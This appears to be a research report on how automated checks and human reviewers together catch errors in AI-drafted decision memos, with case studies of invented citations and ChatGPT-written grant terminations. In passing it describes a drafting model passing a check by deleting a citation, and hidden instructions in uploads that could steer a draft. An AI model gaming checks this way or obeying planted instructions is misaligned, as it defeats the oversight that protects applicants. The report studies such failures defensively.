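The newer experiments offer only hints about unflagged claims, and the hints concern different mechanisms. The explanations in Irons's experiment raised trust in the AI that wrote the answers. If a pass on one sentence does the same, it could make an officer less careful with the rest of the memo, including sentences the check never examined. Flags might have the opposite effect by reminding the officer that the drafting system makes mistakes. Beck's result gives some reason to doubt this, because three wrong figures at the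 start did not make participants more wary. But those participants had no flags and had to notice the errors themselves.

Irons, Beck and Warren did not test this effect directly, because they did not give people a document in which a check had flagged some claims and passed others. To test it directly, researchers would give two groups of reviewers the same memo, show the check's marks to only one group, plant errors among the claims the check left unmarked, and count how many each group missed.

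The display can also mislead, since an unmarked sentence may have passed the check or may never have been checked. If the software highlights only failures in the corrected benefits memo, the untested sentence "The mobility test is not met" looks the same as the three that passed. If the software also put ticks beside those three, the officer could at least see that the fourth had none.

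## Does a check followed by human review catch more errors than review alone?

Adding a check before human review helps if the check catches more errors than it causes the reviewer to miss. Nobody seems to have measured both numbers for AI-written memos, but simple arithmetic shows how far a reviewer's attention can fall before the benefit disappears.

Suppose a check catches a share *c* of the errors it can see, such as unsupported claims, and the reviewer then catches a share *h* of whatever remains. Together they catch

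1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)

of the errors the check can see. Of the errors it can't see, such as a missing letter or a conclusion that doesn't follow, they catch only *h*.

Suppose a batch of memos contains ten errors, five of which a check can detect. An officer who works alone and catches 60% of errors finds six. If the check runs first and catches 67% of the errors it can detect, about the rate of Reader A in Hobbs and Hinson's tests, it finds 3.35 errors on average and leaves 6.65 for the officer. If the officer still catches 60% of those, the check and the officer together find about 7.3 errors. If the officer's rate falls to 30%, they find about 5.3, fewer than the officer found alone. The officer has to catch about 40% of the remaining errors for the total to match review alone.

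The result depends on the mix of errors. If *v* is the share of errors that the check can see and *r* is the officer's rate when working alone, then

break-even rate = (*r* − *vc*) / (1 − *vc*)

| Errors the check can see, out of ten | Found if the officer's rate stays at 60% | Found if it falls to 30% | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 54% |
| 5 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 40% |
| 8 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 14% |

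Where most errors are omissions or bad inferences, even a small drop in the officer's attention cancels the benefit of the check. Checks can help most where human review is already weak. With five errors of each kind, the catch rate of an officer who finds only 40% of them alone would have to fall to about 10% before the check did any harm.

This calculation treats every error as equally harmful, assumes that the officer acts on every correct flag, and leaves out the time lost to false alarms. More importantly, it assumes that the officer finds both kinds of error at the same rate. If the officer still finds three of the five errors that the check can't detect, the check and the officer together find at least 6.35 errors, even if the officer overlooks every unsupported claim that the check passed. If the officer still finds 60% of those claims but only 30% of the errors outside the check's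 scope, the total falls to 5.8. An office can therefore tolerate some inattention to citations that have passed, as long as officers keep looking for missing evidence and weak reasoning.

The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that the officer is as good at finding the errors the check missed as at finding errors in general. That is probably too generous, because items that are hard for a model tend to be hard for people too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, AI agents' plans and possible deception by AI systems. Groups of three unaided people, taking the most common answer, were right on 62.5% of all the items but only 36.7% of those that the model Claude Sonnet got wrong. If the officer's rate on errors that the check missed were lower in the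 same proportion, it would be about 35% instead of 60%, and the check and the officer together would find 6.9 errors instead of 7.3. The loss is modest because the check leaves few visible errors behind.

A fall from 60% to below 40% would be large but plausible. People caught far fewer problems in Skitka's flight simulation when the monitoring aid gave no alert, and in Irons's study when they saw an AI explanation instead of the article. The same proportional falls would take the officer from 60% to about 37% and 32%, respectively. But the aid in Skitka's simulation was supposed to cover the events it missed, and Irons's participants read arguments for the wrong answers. A check that openly leaves omissions to the officer might lower the officer's rate by less.

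### What the officer does with the time saved

The calculations so far assume that a check either leaves the officer's performance unchanged or makes it worse, but a check can also help the officer do the rest of the job better. Software compares the hundredth claim of the day with its source as thoroughly as the first. At the pace of Irons's participants who had the full article, an officer would take about 76 minutes to compare 100 claims with their sources, but about 13 minutes to compare only the 17 that a check like Reader A might flag.

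Suppose the officer skips every claim that passed the check and spends the extra hour reading the file for missing evidence and asking whether the recommendation follows. If the officer catches 80% of the errors that the check can't detect, the check and the officer together find 3.35 of the errors it can detect and 4 of those it can't. That is about 7.4 in all, compared with six for the officer alone. This is the best case for a check, and it depends on the office letting the officer keep that hour. If the office instead doubles the number of memos each officer handles, the check may only replace one kind of error with another.

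Research on public funding suggests that an automated check can reduce reviewers' work. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated a language model's verification of about 7,000 fields from 200 applications and found that, on average, 76% of the verifications needed no human intervention. That figure includes verifications with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, that an evaluator could correct at a glance. But the researchers knew the correct answers when they calculated it, and an evaluator who doesn't yet know which verifications belong to the 76% may still have to look at all of them.

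### Studies of people and checkers together

Few studies measure what a checker and a person catch together. Developers more often report the detection rate of the checker alone and ask users whether they like it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) does this for a system that looks for errors in scientific manuscripts. The studies that measure the combination concern computer code, facts and general test questions, not memos with cited sources.

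McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to write criticisms of code. The models caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review code. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. So a person with a model caught more bugs than a person alone, and the person mainly helped by removing false alarms.

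Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested something closer to a grounding check on 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written for users. Their AI system at Google DeepMind split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence, selected quotations and judged whether the sentence was accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed with the majority. When confidence was 62% or lower, people judged the sentence instead.

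| Who judged the sentences | Judgements that were right (%) |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1 |
| The majority of several people | 80.6 |
| The AI system | 87.7 |
| The AI system, with doubtful sentences going to several people | 89.3 |
| The same, with the people also seeing the system's evidence | 91.3 |

Both combinations clearly beat people working alone, mostly because the AI system was better at the task. The figure in the last row relies on a majority vote, which a single officer can't take. If one person judged each doubtful sentence using the evidence, the figure would be about 89.8%.

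These results are favourable, but in both studies the AI could look for the errors, which were bugs in code or false statements in sentences. By the arithmetic above, a check helps most in that situation. Neither study planted an error that the AI had no way to detect, so neither shows whether people stopped looking for such errors.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss on some items. *CANDY* (2025) found that people at every education level judged Chinese misinformation more accurately with a language model's help. In Shi's study, help from a model barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with one kind of help and 64.5% with the other. But when people chose from three answers that Claude Sonnet suggested, their accuracy on items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Gains on the items that Sonnet got right offset most of that loss.

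In one part of that study, people judged whether plans that an AI agent might carry out were safe, which resembles a reviewer deciding whether to stop something. Without help, they judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans correctly. With help, they judged 81.2% or 84.9% correctly, depending on the kind of help, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. The decline is much smaller than the fall from 60% to 30% in the invented case. Shi and colleagues treat these figures as observational, so other differences between the conditions may partly explain them.

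### Sending people only the doubtful items

Jain's arrangement saves a lot of work, because people judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority judgment of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. But the published accuracy figures imply that the system made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences that it judged with confidence and that no person saw. Even in the best arrangement, those unseen sentences contained roughly three quarters of the remaining errors.

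Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, which slightly inflates the result, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI system alone. The method may do less well on new documents. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Sending each item to whichever of the person or model seemed more reliable gave results 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than always using the better of the two, even with the best-performing rule picked for each combination.

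Choosing perfectly between the people's answers and Sonnet's would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for Sonnet alone to 78.0%. But Sonnet's stated confidence did not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one of each, it ranked the right one higher 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system in Jain's study did one task and its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, while Shi and colleagues set each cut-off using items pooled from several very different tasks. An office with one kind of memo may be closer to Jain's situation, but it would have to test the cut-off on its own labelled files.

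A stricter check leaves more claims for people to review. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic checker that certified only 23% of the claims they evaluated. A person would have to review the rest, even though most of them were traceable.

A more basic problem with decision material is that confidence scores apply only to claims, so they can't flag omissions. Sorting can reduce the time an officer spends on citations, but somebody still has to read each file as a whole.

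### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues also varied what people saw when judging the doubtful sentences, using ten versions of the task with different people in each. Showing people search results and selected quotations was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Where the AI system's verdict was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where its verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

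Adding the system's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the system was right (84% to 86%) and significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. The instructions had repeatedly warned participants that the material could be misleading and the verdict incorrect. Showing two arguments for opposite verdicts avoided this harm but didn't help.

This is a reason for a benefits office to show the officer the sentence from S1, with its surrounding text, beside the memo's claim, and to leave out the tick. The drawback is that the officer has to read the passage and will sometimes reject a claim that a verdict would have led them to accept. The office could still use the verdict without showing it to the officer, for instance to send a faulty draft back before the officer sees it.

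The advantage may also fade with practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after they had gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered accuracy overall. An officer who has decided hundreds of claims is probably more like the practised group than the novices.

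Readers ignored those warnings, so officers may also ignore a notice about what the check did not cover. But such a notice can give the officer a specific task, which a general warning that the output may be wrong does not. For example, "This check did not look for missing documents" could become a question that the officer has to answer, such as "Which documents in the file does the memo not mention?" Answering it takes a minute or two and targets the errors that matter most in the arithmetic. None of the experiments described here tested such a notice, so an office that adopts one should measure whether it works.

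### Asking for a judgement first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs for this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. The simulated AI identified that ingredient in 75% of the meals.

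| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all meals (%) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong (%) | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| AI's wrong choice followed (%) | – | 64 | 48 |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of what people lost by seeing wrong advice, and kept the overall benefit of the AI. If a first judgement helped as much for the benefits officer whose rate had fallen from 60% to 30%, the rate would rise to about 44%. The officer and the check would then find 6.3 errors together instead of 5.3, which would just about justify the check.

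The experiment found no significant difference between the three designs, so it doesn't show that writing down an answer works better than having to wait. People also found the forcing designs more complex. Choosing an ingredient is a much smaller task than assessing a case file. An officer who reaches a full decision on a case before opening the memo has already done most of the work the memo was supposed to save.

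People who write their answers can also include the model's error alongside their own correct answer. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used a language model to write answers to employees' questions from company documents. Three forcing designs, called Highlighting, Formulate and Read First, improved the quality of the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage when the model invented something. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the model's answer to it, even where the two conflicted. This can happen in a decision letter, though not in a multiple-choice test. An officer might write that the file doesn't settle how far the applicant can walk on bad days, then paste in the memo's statement that the mobility test is not met.

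People in the Formulate condition also used more of the model's text on tasks without the forcing step. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest they did this to make up for their earlier effort. If that happens more generally, reviewers in an office that requires a first judgement on every tenth file might give less attention to the other nine.

A quicker version would ask for one judgement, on the point that decides the case. Before the memo appears, the officer could read S1 and S3 and write down how far the applicant can walk on a bad day and which document shows it. In the invented case no document shows it, and an officer who has just written "not in the file" should find it harder to accept the refusal. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that forcing designs assume people know when a subject is beyond them. An officer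 may confidently misread a medical letter, and writing that reading down first won't correct it.

### Making verification cheap

People who accept wrong advice may be avoiding work that doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

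In small and medium mazes, people who saw the route followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw only the suggested exit. In the largest mazes, where solving the puzzle unaided took a lot of effort, the route reduced over-reliance. Further studies found that over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and that it also fell when correct answers paid more. The highlighted route was easier to check than a written list of turns. (Beck's bonus, which few participants could win, had no such effect.)

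The same reasoning can be put in numbers for the benefits officer. Opening a source is worthwhile if

chance that the claim is wrong × cost of missing the error > cost of looking

Suppose a missed error adds 20 minutes to the officer's later work. If 10% of claims are unsupported, looking up a claim's source is worth up to two minutes of the officer's time. After a check like Reader A, about 4% of the claims that pass are unsupported, so looking up the source is worth only about 48 seconds. If finding the passage takes 90 seconds, looking it up was worthwhile before the office introduced the check but no longer is. If the passage appears beside the claim and takes ten seconds to read, reading it is worthwhile in both cases. A better check therefore needs to come with quicker access to the source, or officers will stop looking.

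Counting only the officer's 20 minutes also leaves out most of the harm, which falls on an applicant who loses the allowance. An officer who saves time by not looking may be acting reasonably under the office's own targets, in which case the remedy is to change them.

Some explanations don't make checking easier. A maze route that goes through a wall is visibly wrong, and a quotation containing "on good days" makes an error almost as easy to see. A fluent paragraph defending the claim takes effort to evaluate and may contain no visible fault. This could explain why the explanations in Irons's experiment did harm while the maze routes helped. Showing the source passage also does little for errors that have no passage to show.

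### Planting known errors

An office can't tell from ordinary work what share of errors its officers catch, because nobody counts the ones they miss. It can find out by adding memos with known errors to the queue. Hopkins argues in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back* that an organisation claiming human review as a safeguard should know whether reviewers catch realistic failures under normal working conditions. Hopkins works in the UK public sector and writes from experience of risk and investigations, not from an experiment.

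Language models can miss most of the errors in material they review. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers introduced errors into a table of data from published studies and asked a language model to review it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four irrelevant passages. It caught none of the 40 cells that the researchers had filled by swapping rows or columns, and it cited page numbers to support its approval of them. A reader who didn't know about the errors would have thought the review careful. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content.

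Sampling ordinary work isn't a good substitute for planting errors because real errors are rare. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), 1,000 items contain 20 defects. A representative sample of 100 would contain two, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Even 20 planted errors give a wide margin of error. If officers catch 12 of them, the 95% range for the detection rate is roughly 39% to 81%, which includes both a good rate and one around the break-even point.

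An office could also use planted errors of both kinds to run the comparison missing from the research, between officers who see a check's marks and officers who don't. It would need about 95 errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, and more if several errors are in the same memo or go to the same officer. A large benefits agency could do that over a few months, but a small office would have to pool results with others.

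Planting memos with deliberate errors has considerable drawbacks. Somebody has to write convincing errors, and officers spend time on cases that don't exist. The office must be certain that no planted memo leads to a real decision. Officers who know about the test may read more carefully, which is welcome, but the measured rate will then overstate how many errors they catch if the planting later stops. If managers use the results to punish individuals, officers may protect themselves by rejecting everything, so the office also has to count how many sound memos they reject.

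### Time and the power to refuse

All of these measures depend on officers being able to act on the errors they find. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which records a rejection but lets the process continue, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what happens next. In a benefits office, the difference is whether the payment system can issue a refusal while the officer's objection is still open. An office can test this by objecting to a refusal in a dummy case and seeing whether the refusal letter still goes out.

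The approval also has to stay attached to the text the officer read. Hopkins recommends tying it to a specific version, so that nobody can replace a corrected draft without the change being visible. This is easy to do, since software can record a fingerprint of the approved memo and block any other version from being sent. He adds that reviewers need to know when a file contains text that software can read but the page doesn't show, because hidden instructions in an applicant's upload could affect the draft.

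Time is harder to provide. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check. The tool may still be worthwhile, but an office that counts only the ten minutes saved will give the officer too little time to review. Refusing a memo also has to be about as easy as accepting it. Beck's participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type a correction, and an officer who must write a page to refuse a memo, but only click to accept it, has a similar incentive to accept.

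More time doesn't guarantee better decisions: in Shi's study, people took considerably longer under some conditions without consistently becoming more accurate. Officers also need to know the rule well enough to use the time, and they need someone to ask when the file doesn't contain the answer. For the applicant with good days and bad days, the officer needs to be able to postpone the decision and write to the doctor. If the system offers only "Accept" and "Reject", or counts a postponed case as a missed target, an officer who has noticed the problem may still approve the refusal.

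## What do failures in real use show, and what do courts and laws require?

In April 2025 the acting head of an American agency objected to some of the AI-written reasons for ending grants, but the termination letters still went out under his name.

### Grants ended with one-line reasons

The agency was the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, museums and archives. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit in the Executive Office of the President, and were looking for grants to end, especially those related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions from a spreadsheet and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

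Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, found that 1,057 grants ended solely because this process had linked them to DEI. ChatGPT had linked DEI to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and to old recordings of Boston Pops concerts. McMahon saw "not a scintilla of evidence" that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether such reasons made sense. The government could not name one case in which Fox had read a reason, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

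A strict grounding check might have flagged some of these reasons. The description of the concert recordings supports a claim about preserving old broadcasts, but not the claim that preserving them promotes DEI. But without a definition of DEI, an LLM judge would have had to guess what the term covered, as ChatGPT did.

Other reasons would easily have passed a check against their sources. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, which the grant's description called the worst anti-Black violence of the Reconstruction era. ChatGPT's reason was that the film explores an event that greatly affected Black civil rights. The description supports that statement, but McMahon ruled that ending the grant on that basis was unconstitutional racial discrimination. A source check would not have revealed this fault, which lay in using the fact as a reason to end the grant.

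A reviewer who knew the agency's work could have caught both kinds of problem. Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects minority cultures, and nothing in the record suggests that Fox or Cavanaugh had read that law. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did recognise bad reasons, although nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote them. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but acknowledged in the same email that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. His review was advisory in Jarmak's sense, since his objection changed nothing.

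McMahon ruled against the terminations because they discriminated unlawfully and DOGE had no legal authority to make them. More coherent reasons would not have made them lawful. She did not decide the separate claim that ending so many grants without considering each one was arbitrary. The ruling does not create a general duty to review AI output. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations.

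Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, concludes more broadly that nominal human involvement may give an organisation little protection. It treats the absence of any disagreement with ChatGPT as a warning sign. A benefits office could check for this by counting how often its officers overrule the memos. A low count might only mean that the memos are good, so the office would also need to know how many planted errors the officers catch.

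The outcome of the case also depended on records that the government did not hand over at first. It first produced 27 documents, none of which showed any use of ChatGPT, and then about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record. An office that wants to show later that a review took place would need to keep the prompt, each draft, the check's verdicts and the officer's changes.

### Invented references in official reports

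The faults in several other official documents were much easier to detect. iAfrica, a news site, describes these three:

| Document | What was wrong | What people did | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft national AI policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources were invented | The minister thought it most plausible that staff had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them | Look-up of each source |
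| Deloitte's report for Australia's employment department, 2025 | References contained errors, and academics alleged fabricated quotations | Deloitte used generative AI and delivered the report with the errors in it | Look-up, and a search for the quoted words |
| A threat report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong | ENISA published the report and later admitted that it contained invented sources | Look-up of each source |

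South Africa withdrew its policy, which iAfrica calls the first formal withdrawal of a government document over AI-invented content. Deloitte published a corrected version and repaid part of its A$440,000 fee. People outside each organisation documented the faults after publication: a civil rights group and journalists in South Africa, academics in Australia, and researchers at a German university.

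A quick spot check could easily have missed them. If exactly six of the 67 sources in the South African policy were invented, a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one invented source. For the ENISA report, the chance would have been about 42%, and the reviewer would have needed to look up more than 50 footnotes to raise it to 95%. Software does this job better than a reviewer who checks a sample because it can look up every entry.

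Someone still has to deal with the false alarms. The most sensitive tool that Badalova and Mayr tested flagged about half of the genuine references. At that rate, it would flag about 31 of the other 61 references in the South African policy. False alarms may be more common in policy documents than in academic papers, because policy documents cite government reports and web pages that scholarly databases don't list.

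### The teen pregnancy policy

A dispute over American health funding involved invented references, real ones that didn't support the text, and a conclusion that didn't follow. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) changed the rules for a programme to prevent teen pregnancy, so that organisations seeking funding would have to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. The department cited seven articles in support.

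One of the plaintiffs' lawyers looked up all seven, and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports what she found. Two articles did not exist. Three more were attributed to real authors, but the journals named had never published the articles. Those authors had published similarly titled articles elsewhere, but these did not support the department's claims either. One was about rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with several partners, and the department had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

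Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in his opinion that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations." As 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* points out, he did not find that the department had used AI. It is also unclear who, if anyone, checked the references.

A look-up would have flagged five of the seven citations, because two had no record and three named the wrong journal. If someone had then corrected the titles and journals of those three, they would have passed the look-up. A grounding check would still have been needed to show that a study of adults doesn't support a claim about teenagers.

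The remaining fault was in the reasoning. By law, three quarters of the programme's money goes to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. The department required body literacy even for that money, although its own notice described a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Crosscheck quotes Cooper making this point. A reader who knew the funding law could have seen the problem without opening any of the seven articles. But there would have been no reason for a grounding check to flag it, because the sentence about missing standards may well be accurate.

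On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until he makes a final ruling. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, he did not restore the grants the department had already ended because he doubted that his court had jurisdiction to do so. His objections went beyond the references. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes him as writing that the department had given no explanation or evidence for funding only abstinence strategies, which seven sound articles about body literacy would not have supplied.

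### A correction that nobody read

Sometimes a reviewer catches the fault, but the correction introduces new ones. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course on using AI in legal work.

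Software that searched each decision for the quoted words would have caught the quotations that weren't there. Catching the misrepresented ones might have needed software that compared meaning. The clerk had seen only the first version, but any check had to run on the corrected one. Claude wrote both the original errors and the corrections, so the corrected version needed checking at least as much as the first.

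A correction can also hide a fault. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a party deleted invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reports that the court called this a cover-up. A check that tests only cited claims would have found nothing wrong with the new version, but Zhang and colleagues' rule, which counts every uncited claim as a failure, would have flagged those statements.

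If an office lets its drafting model respond to flags, and the check rejects the sentence "The applicant walks 200 metres unaided (S1)", the model's easiest repair is to delete "(S1)". The office can catch this by comparing the drafts before and after the change and showing the officer any claim that has lost its citation.

### Which failures come to light

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material that AI systems have made up. Hobbs and Hinson report that it held 2,292 cases from more than 40 countries in November 2026. Vaquill analysed the 2,184 cases listed a month earlier. Of these, 1,492 were American, and in 885 of those the person responsible had no lawyer. American cases involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 in 2026.

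These totals do not separate invented cases from false quotations or misrepresented rulings, although Charlotin says the content is "typically fake citations". They also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The rise could reflect more use of AI, more judges and opponents looking for errors, or both.

With a few exceptions, a case enters the database only if a court finds or implies that a party relied on invented material. This strongly favours faults that are easy to prove. An opponent can show that a cited case doesn't exist by searching for it and finding nothing. The judge can repeat the search in a minute, and the other side can say little in reply. Showing that a filing left out an important case is harder, because the opponent has to find that case and persuade the judge that it matters. The judge may also regard the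 filing as just a weak argument, and would then have no reason to mention AI.

Suppose a set of AI-written filings contains 100 invented cases and 100 important omissions. If courts identify 30 of the inventions and attribute 3 of the omissions to AI, inventions make up 91% of the known faults (30 of 33) but only half of all faults. These detection rates are hypothetical, but any large difference between them would distort the known record. When people compared AI-written clinical notes with transcripts instead of waiting for complaints, omissions made up more than half of the errors they found.

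Even invented cases can get past opposing lawyers, who missed two in *Dec v. Mullin*, a 2026 appeal. The official reports above were public, and any academic or journalist could check their reference lists. A benefits memo has far fewer readers. The applicant may see only the refusal letter, and a successful appeal might establish that the applicant qualifies without anyone learning that the memo had ignored the doctor. The office's records would then show a decision changed on appeal, but no AI error.

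Court cases show that people sign documents without checking them, even when their own professional standing is at risk. The cases don't establish that invented citations are the main danger, or that a look-up tool removes most of the danger.

### What courts ask of lawyers

The National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, a case before the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A lawyer cited two cases that don't exist and included a false quotation. He first denied using AI, then said he had copied the passage from another brief. The court said it was concerned about "trained lawyers failing to check the accuracy of legal citations and quotations".

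That requires citations to be checked. The court only admonished the lawyer, partly because the invented cases were cited for a legal standard that was correct and undisputed. It also criticised the opposing lawyers, less strongly, for missing the errors, but did not impose a formal duty to check an opponent's citations.

The Tenth Circuit, which covers six western states, has proposed a more specific rule. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the September 2026 draft would require a person to review any filing prepared with generative AI and verify its authorities, quotations and citations. An automatic check could help that person but not replace them. As described, the rule would not require the reviewer to judge whether the argument is sound or check what it leaves out.

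Other duties partly fill that gap. Vaquill notes that under existing rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced the citation. The Fifth Circuit considered but rejected a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. Judges can also punish lawyers for signing filings they haven't read. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over filings that cited invented cases, and barred two of them from her court for two years. The Straits Times quotes her warning about lawyers who serve as "a rubberstamp" for others' work.

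So a lawyer has to check the citations and take responsibility for the argument. The duty to take responsibility for the argument is older than AI, and it is harder for courts to tell when a lawyer has neglected it.

### What the law asks of agencies

McMahon quotes a different test, which the US Supreme Court set in 1983 for decisions by federal agencies. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision satisfactorily. A court can overturn the decision if the agency "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

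This standard doesn't mention AI or citations, but it covers the fault that grounding checks can't detect. If it applied to the invented benefits office, a refusal that ignored the May letter would be hard to defend, even if every citation in the memo were correct. To meet the standard, somebody has to understand the evidence well enough to know which parts are important. In practice, citations would also need to be checked, because an agency can't have examined an article that doesn't exist.

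Some newer rules set requirements for the reviewer. Sidley cites California's rules for businesses that automate significant decisions, under which human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer understands and analyses the system's output and has the authority to change the decision. McDonald would have failed the authority requirement, and Fox would have failed the requirement to understand the output, since he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted DEI.

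After a Deloitte report for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador also turned out to contain false citations, the Canadian government began requiring bidders for its contracts to declare every intended use of AI, iAfrica reports. Buyers can use these declarations to decide where to look for errors, but the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

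- understand its abilities and limits
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically, or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to benefits systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

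If the two articles had applied to the NEH, they would have dealt with much of what went wrong there. The acting chair would have had to know that he was reading a chatbot's output and have the power to reverse it. The articles are less convincing on automation bias. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of the bias, but awareness may not be enough, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training and instructions. Neither article requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

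Article 14 also concentrates on understanding the system rather than the evidence in a particular case. A benefits officer could know exactly how the drafting model works and where it tends to fail without knowing that a doctor's letter arrived in May. Article 26's competence requirement may extend to understanding the evidence, depending on how courts and regulators interpret it.

Neither article requires anyone to check citations, so an office that follows both would still have to decide whether to run a grounding check and whether to require its officers to open the file.
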